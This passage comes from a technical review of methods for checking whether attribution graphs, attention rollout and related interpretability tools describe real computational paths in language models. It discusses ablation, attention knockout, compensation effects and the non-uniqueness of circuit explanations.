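In the first broad test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They compared three predictors of the size of this change: the feature's influence on the output, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence predicted the change best and activation worst. This supports adding up paths with several steps, because direct edges alone predicted the change less well.

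The second test, again on 20 prompts, measured the effects of features on one another. They ablated every feature in the graph, using constrained patching in the feature's own layer and the next two, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed as a fraction of its original value. The influence of one feature on another had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

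A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that influence ranks pairs of features in roughly the right order, but it is little evidence of the size of an effect and no evidence of its direction. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute value of each change. The correlation would have been the same if the graph had shown every inhibiting feature as an activating one.

### The same change in two models

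For the third test, they made the same change to the residual stream at one token position in both the local replacement model and the original model. They added a random direction, added a feature's encoder vector, or perturbed an earlier feature. They consider the last of these the most similar to what happens in normal use. At every later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two resulting vectors.

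One layer after the change, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart and would have this same error, because their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. The replacement model therefore gets the size of the change about right at this point, and its direction roughly right.

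The agreement gets much worse over further layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual vector also raises the divisor, which limits its effect on later layers. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it lacks this limit.

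Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster after several, at least for the largest transcoders. The test therefore gives no clear reason to trust one kind of graph over the other.

This comparison can reveal mistakes that an ablation misses. Suppose the two-layer logic model from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* receives the input *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1. The first layer computes *e* = *g* = 1 and the second combines them into *i* = 1, but the cross-layer transcoder uses a single feature that writes all three values. If we ablate this feature in the first layer only, *e* and *g* fall to 0, so the model's second layer returns 0. If we ablate it in both layers, we remove *i* directly. Both ablations remove *i*, as the graph predicts, even though the graph omits the step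 that computes *i* from *e* and *g*.

If we set *e* alone to 0, the original's *i* falls to ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, while the transcoder's feature still supplies 1.

### Results that are nearly bound to agree

Some successful predictions are not evidence about the model. Steering with frozen attention, as in the acronym test, is almost certain to confirm direct edges, and Ameisen and colleagues say that agreement is guaranteed when the patch ends at the target feature's layer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes an edge in its transcoder graphs as a direct causal contribution, but an edge is guaranteed to be one only in the local replacement model.

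The correlation of 0.72 therefore partly results from how it was measured. It includes pairs of features within two layers of each other, for which the patch covers the whole distance. It also includes pairs much further apart, and a separate correlation for those would be more informative.

Effects two or more steps from the inhibited feature are the real test of the graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a word. Inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, but whether C and the word's logit also fall depends on the original model, provided that the patch ends early enough for the model's MLPs to respond.

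For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, features for the final digits 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for either final digit weakened the whole final-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 5, but left the other path mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would give. The graph correctly predicted which path would weaken, but not always the model's answer.

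Perturbing the model can also test missing edges. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "sport" features and another from features for Jordan, and the two meet at "basketball". Suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a comparatively small one on the other group, which supports drawing the paths as parallel.

### Frozen attention and strong interventions

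All of these experiments kept attention at its original values, as the graphs do, so an experiment can agree with a graph while both miss an effect that depends on where a head attends. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention kept the answer from changing. Kamath and colleagues later intervened on attention directly. For the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est", reducing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms such as "peu" and "faible" instead of "grand".

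In experiments on single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed meaningfully. This is a weakness because a transcoder feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so the intervention puts the model in an unusual state. They suspect that their patches capture only part of each mechanism and that a stronger intervention compensates for the rest. That is plausible, but a weak response to ordinary ablation could also mean that the feature matters less than it appears to in the graph.

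As in the acronym test, they also typically used the layer range with the largest effect, which overstates how much a feature usually matters. Neither weakness applies to the correlation of 0.72, which comes from plain ablation over a fixed but arbitrary number of layers.

Most of the single-prompt experiments change whole groups of features and check only whether later groups get stronger or weaker. This may explain why they can succeed even though comparing the two models shows large differences after several layers. A graph can show the correct groups supporting an answer even if it is wrong about how strongly each feature supports it.

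### Compensation after ablation

A path can also fail these tests even though the model uses it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute all later layers.

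For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures had little correlation except in late layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more to the answer. Some MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less.

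Suppose the ablated layer normally adds 4 to the logit. If ablating it makes a later attention layer add 2 more and the MLPs subtract 1 less, the logit falls by only 1.

The compensation is usually partial, and it is fairly local, since the other attention layers hardly changed. It occurred in the Chinchilla model even though that model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might teach a model to work without them. But the experiments removed whole attention layers, so they do not show how often a single head or feature has a backup. McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the later layer restores only the logit or also the missing content that other layers would have used.

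For heads, the evidence includes the backup name movers in GPT-2 and the "Aunt Sally" experiment. In that experiment, Kamath and colleagues could steer fewer than half as many heads and get the same effect when they froze the attention of the other heads.

Freezing attention prevents other heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, so a feature's contribution is easier to see. But the result applies to a model that cannot redirect its attention, and removing the same feature from a freely running model may change the answer less. A convincing test would report results with and without frozen attention, and ablate the suspected backup together with the original path.

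### Cutting attention edges

A more direct test of a link between two positions is to stop one from attending to the other. Geva and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out how models complete factual statements. They block the chosen edges over a range of layers and measure how much the prediction worsens.

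Their experiments suggest that, for the prompt about Honus Wagner, early MLPs would add facts about him to the vectors at his name, and attention would later bring the relevant fact, "baseball", to the last position. A graph that connected the name to the last position only in the earliest layers would contradict this account.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) used a slightly modified version to compare languages. It blocked attention from the last position to the subject, and separately to the words that express the relation, such as "plays the sport of". Performance fell most when the blocked edges were in layers 10 to 20, and the pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts. This is good evidence that the answer depends on what the edges in these layers carry.

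An edge that looks unimportant in this test may still matter, because content may have moved between the two positions before the first blocked layer, or may travel through a third position. Geva and colleagues point out the first problem, but note that they aimed to find edges that are critical even when such leakage occurs, so the limitation affects negative results more than positive ones.

A knockout is also less specific than an edge between two features. It blocks everything the heads would carry between the two positions, so it can show that a link matters but not which feature makes it matter. And cutting edges may harm the answer simply by disturbing the layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between named options, controls for this. It blocks attention from an option's marker to the option's name, over four consecutive layers or all of them. It then blocks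 other kinds of edge in the same layers, such as from the marker to the question or to the other options. If only the first knockout changes the decision, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

### Scores that depend on the kind of ablation

Before attribution graphs appeared, researchers had noticed that ablation can mean many things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) describes an ablation method by six choices.

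| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or sparse features |
| Part of the graph | Nodes, edges, or whole branches |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore parts of a damaged one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

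No two of the earlier studies they compared made all of these choices the same way. According to Ameisen and colleagues' summary, the scores were also highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method.

The choice of replacement value alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's logit on one prompt and an average of 4 on similar prompts. Replacing its output with zero lowers the logit by 5, the head's whole contribution, which makes the head look vital. Replacing it with the average lowers the logit by only 1. Both numbers are correct, but the second counts only what the head adds on this prompt beyond its average.

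*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a similar conflict in open models. Severing selected attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B caused a drop of only about 8%, compared with 84% for MLP layers. By this test, attention contributes little to recalling facts. But when the researchers knocked out layers and counted correct predictions instead, early attention layers mattered substantially. They consider the second test more reliable. In GPT and Llama models, removing early MLP layers did the most harm, so a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

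Tests of attribution graphs involve the same choices, and constrained patching also requires choosing a range of layers. A score such as 0.72 is therefore hard to compare with one from another paper unless both used the same procedure.

### Tests on open models

*DifFRACT* repeated the test of feature pairs on the open image-generation model FLUX.1[schnell], using per-layer transcoders. The researchers ablated one source feature at a time and compared the effect on a target feature with the influence in the graph. They did this in the original model because ablations in the local replacement model could only have confirmed that model's own graph. They judge the result comparable to that of Ameisen and colleagues, although the two tests are not identical. The 86 target features came from their case studies and are not an independent sample, but the researchers did not select the source features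 within each graph.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well six transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters match an MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to very small changes in its input. In late layers, all six matched the Jacobian less well than the MLP's own neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. The features that don't copy a single neuron reached only about 0.1 in most layers. A graph whose main path runs through such features may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a small perturbation. The test covers one MLP at a time, so it does not show how the errors combine along a path.

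A test is also more demanding when researchers decide in advance what would count against the explanation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen use feature circuits to study whether models plan a rhyming word before they write it. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Hanna and Ameisen require that the model represent the word before producing it, and that this representation causally affect whether the word appears. A feature that is active early but has no effect on the word would not meet the second requirement, however prominent it is in the graph.

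## What an edge denotes, and whether a chain of edges is a literal path

An experiment can confirm a drawn path only if its edges imply something about how the model would respond. The four kinds of graph differ greatly in how much their edges imply about that response.

| | Attention rollout | Maximum flow | Information flow routes | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Token position at each layer | Token position at each layer | Vector at a position after each block | Active feature, input token, error node or output token |
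| Number on an edge | Average attention weight, with half reserved for the old vector | The same number, used as a capacity | Share of a sum of vectors, scored by closeness to the sum | Amount that the source adds to the target's pre-activation |
| Sign | None | None | Lost, because opposing terms score zero | Kept on edges, lost in influence scores |
| Held fixed | Attention weights and the residual half | Attention weights and the residual half | Attention weights and normalisation divisors | Attention weights, normalisation divisors and error terms |
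| Combined along a path | Product of the edges, summed over paths | Smallest edge, with capacity shared between paths | Not combined | Product of the edges' absolute shares, summed over paths |
| Implied result of an intervention | At most a ranking of tokens by the effect of removing them | At most a ranking of tokens by the effect of removing them | No definite size or direction | Change in the target's pre-activation if the source is removed and all else stays fixed |

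All four methods use recorded attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs account for what flows between positions "but not why the model moved that information". The same is true of the other three methods.

### Four conditions for a literal path

Calling a chain of edges a literal path implies four things. First, each edge matches an operation that the model performs on the given input. Second, the numbers on the edges can be combined to calculate how much the first node contributes to the last. Third, cutting an edge changes the model's behaviour in the way the graph indicates. Fourth, the path still appears under other reasonable choices of units, such as single neurons instead of whole MLPs.

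| Condition | Attention rollout | Maximum flow | Information flow routes | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges match operations | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Numbers combine | Only in a simpler network | No | No | Approximately, in the local replacement model |
| Cuts have the predicted effect | No | No | Not reliably | Often, for groups of features |
| Path survives other units | No | No | No | Not as a single chain |

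A graph can fail all four and still be useful, as rollout is for ranking the words of an agreement sentence.

### Edges and operations

The softmax gives every position that a head can see a weight above zero, so a rollout graph has an edge for each of these positions whatever the prompt is. Rollout computes the number on an edge by averaging the heads' weights and reserving half for the old vector, but the model does neither and never uses that number. Maximum flow starts from the same numbers, and the flow it assigns to an edge isn't always unique.

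Ferrando and Voita's edges meet the condition, because each stands either for vectors that a block actually adds to the residual stream or for the previous residual vector itself. Ferrando and Voita describe the terms of an attention block as "independent channels" that converge in the next vector, but the channels are independent only while the attention weights are held fixed.

An edge in an attribution graph passes through the original model's attention heads and residual stream, but it starts at a transcoder's decoder vector and ends at an encoder vector, neither of which is part of the original model. If an MLP in the original model computes something close to the feature, the edge describes a step in that model's computation. Otherwise, it describes a step only in the replacement model.

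Even in the replacement model, a large weight between two features doesn't mean one ever affects the other. Ameisen and colleagues ranked the features connected to a "say a game name" feature by weight, ignoring how often they were active. Many of the top-ranked features had no clear relation to games. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The graph for a single prompt largely avoids this problem because it includes only active features and multiplies each weight by the source's activation.

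### Combining numbers along a chain

For rollout, Abnar and Zuidema assume that token identities mix linearly according to the attention weights *A*. If each layer only replaced its vectors *V* with *AV*, a rollout score would be the exact coefficient of a token's embedding in the final vector. In a transformer, OV matrices and MLPs also change the vectors, so a later head may carry over only the part of a vector that a given token did not supply.

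Information flow routes have the same difficulty and don't attempt the calculation.

The signed edges of an attribution graph better predict the effect of removing a feature. Suppose that feature A adds 3 to feature B, another source adds 1, and B's activation is 4. B in turn adds 2 to feature C. Removing A lowers B from 4 to 1, so B adds 0.5 to C instead of 2, a loss of 1.5. The loss calculated from the graph is the same, since A supplies three quarters of B's input and three quarters of 2 is 1.5. But if B's threshold is above 1, this figure is too low, because B switches off and C loses the full 2.

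It also fails for influence scores when the inputs have mixed signs. If A adds 6 to B and another source subtracts 2, B's activation is again 4. Weakening A by 10% lowers B by 0.6 and C by 0.3. Influence scores use absolute values, so A's share of B's input is 6/8, which implies that C falls by only 0.15, half the true amount. The signed edges therefore predict the effect of a small change better than the influence scores used to choose which nodes stay in the drawing.

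These calculations apply to the local replacement model, and they need a chain that reaches back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace such a chain when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show where the refusal features got their input.

### Why vectors are not conserved

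Maximum flow requires conservation, meaning that as much leaves each intermediate node as enters it. This holds for water in pipes, where sending more through one pipe leaves less for the others, but it need not hold in a transformer, which can copy, amplify and cancel vectors.

The total length of a component, summed across positions, isn't conserved from layer to layer. If a token's vector has a component of length 1, two heads can each copy it in full to a different position while the original stays in place, making the total 3. An MLP at each new position can then double the copy there, making the total 5. Later heads can carry both doubled copies to the final position, where they add up to 4, and another head can cancel them by writing −4. In real models, researchers have found induction heads that copy tokens, some MLPs that strengthen content already present, and some later heads that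 erase what an earlier head wrote.

Attention weights don't limit what gets through. A head with an attention weight of 0.01 and an OV matrix that lengthens vectors a hundredfold adds as much as a head with a weight of 1 that copies them unchanged. The low-dimensional vector inside a head does limit how many directions the head can carry, but not how strongly it carries them. This limit is the same for every pair of positions, whatever the attention weight.

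Nor is information in Shannon's sense conserved, since sending a message down a second channel takes nothing away from the first.

Rollout keeps a constant total, since its scores for the input tokens sum to 1. The total influence in an unpruned attribution graph is also constant if one counts error nodes along with tokens. But these totals are constant only because the methods scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. This scaling divides up the credit for an output, and one could do it whatever happened to the vectors between input and output.

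Inhibition is the hardest case to describe as a flowing substance. An inactive feature passes nothing on, yet Haiku's answers about famous people depend on its "can't answer" features staying inactive.

### Cutting an edge

Attention weights don't reliably predict whether a single edge matters, and BERT's separator tokens are one example. Knockout experiments have found attention edges that do matter, but by cutting edges, not by looking for large weights.

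A large contribution is a better sign, but not a reliable one. Information flow routes found most of the heads in the name circuit but did worse than random edges in some *MIB* tests. One reason may be that a component can add a large vector that is nearly the same on every prompt.

Whether a cut confirms an edge depends on what replaces the missing activation, so we can't get a definite prediction from a graph that doesn't specify the replacement. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed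 almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons even though they carried no information about the particular capital.

Attribution graphs have passed more demanding tests. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features in the model weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

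This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on that step, because the graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the swap doesn't measure each route's share. Some swaps also needed stronger interventions, particularly when the new features represented a place that isn't a US state. Given these limits and the errors that build up over several layers, the swaps support the order of the groups in a graph more than the numbers on individual edges.

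### The same computation in different units

Suppose a model stores two numbers, $h_1$ from token A and $h_2$ from token B, and its output is $h_1$. The only path to the output starts at A. Now describe the same numbers as

$$u = h_1 + h_2, \qquad v = h_1 - h_2, \qquad \text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v$$

Token B now has two paths to the output, a positive one through *u* and a negative one through *v*. They cancel, so B's total effect is zero in both descriptions, but only one description contains these paths. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, an influence score based on absolute values would be as high for B as for A. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that changing the basis of a circuit's hidden variables, and adjusting its functions to match, gives another circuit with the same output.

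An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which limits how freely researchers can rewrite it and gives them a reason to treat neurons as units. The residual stream has no comparable step, so the choice of directions there depends much more on the method.

The choice of units affects the paths even when every unit is a real part of the model. If an MLP's score of 0.5 in an information flow graph were spread evenly over the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 small MLP, each neuron would get about 0.00016, far below the usual threshold of 0.04. The route through the MLP would disappear, although the MLP would still add the same vector. Rollout and maximum flow change similarly when computed for separate heads instead of an average. In attribution graphs, changing the transcoder turned a path of seven Copenhagen features into features in a single layer.

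*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used two automated patching methods to compare circuits built from different units. Circuits of whole components were consistent but not specific to one behaviour, and circuits of MLP neurons were the reverse. Preliminary results suggested that circuits of features were neither. No choice of units has yet produced paths that are both consistent and specific.

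### Routes present in the network

Ferrando and Voita open their paper with a literal reading: "Information flows by routes inside the network via mechanisms implemented in the model." Their graphs are meant to represent these routes. Similar language is still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose edges represent information flow between components.

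This reading is mostly right for single edges, since the vectors exist and anyone can recompute them. It is too strong for whole routes, because which edges a route includes depends on the threshold.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a more general form of realism. They argue that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, an "ur-explanation", which researchers try to extract. In their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer across a distribution of inputs, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

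This standard has to require many inputs, because on a single prompt the error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model matches every layer. To meet it, the features in a single prompt's graph would have to keep matching the activations on other prompts without new corrections from error nodes.

### Hypotheses that need checking

Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. make a more modest claim. Lindsey et al. write that attribution graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms operating in the underlying model", and they warn that effects over several steps may not exist in that model. To test these hypotheses more fairly, they label and group the features before measuring an intervention's effects.

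"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. The confirmed cases show that the method can find real mechanisms, but not how likely an untested graph is to be right.

This reading fits the evidence best because it treats the "Texas" step as established and a long chain of untested features as a proposal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be falsifiable, so the two positions are compatible. They disagree more about how much researchers may claim before testing than about what to test. Both face the problem that several different graphs might pass the same tests.

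### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in different ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. Both methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ.

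The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be implemented. They tested each match by changing internal values and checking whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same result. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether, so passing an intervention test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

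The median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

### Replies to non-uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might differ from toy networks, but say that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale. Later evidence from real models makes it less likely that it does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, extracted from five Pythia models using common and rare tokens. The circuits had different edges, even when they were extracted repeatedly using the same kind of token. Yet edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

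The researchers conclude that the algorithm picks one subgraph from a set of interchangeable ones. If so, different graphs don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. They could see this only by testing the chosen edges themselves. When they kept every outgoing edge of the chosen components, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points, even though this barely tested the particular edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also obtained different circuits by varying reasonable analysis choices, but reports that those circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

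Yavuz found that separate subsets of a single group of neurons can have the same effect on a model's answer. He tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions. In one question, about *The Lion King*, the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". For each question he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

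Such alternatives were more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was small. They existed in 13 of those 15 cases, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger preference. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The experiment also concerns sets of neurons, not the paths between them. Still, it suggests that a method may find several explanations because the model has more than one way to reach an answer, and not only because the method is weak.

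Another reply is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify each omission. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in this than in choosing the smallest circuit, since they found that simplicity could not single out one explanation. One extra node is also a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Many of the 85 circuits might fail the stricter test, because the search checked only whether each circuit was sufficient on its own. The test would be hard for a pruned attribution graph to pass.

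One can also deny that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic position without endorsing it, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention". In their view, researchers may divide a network differently for different purposes, just as a biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule without one level being more real than the others.

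This is a good defence of using rollout to rank words and an attribution graph to plan an intervention, but it doesn't make conflicting graphs equally acceptable. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and kind of simplification, so differences in level don't account for the conflicts they found. The two Copenhagen graphs also conflict in this way, and intervening on "Denmark" in the original model would give evidence for one or the other.
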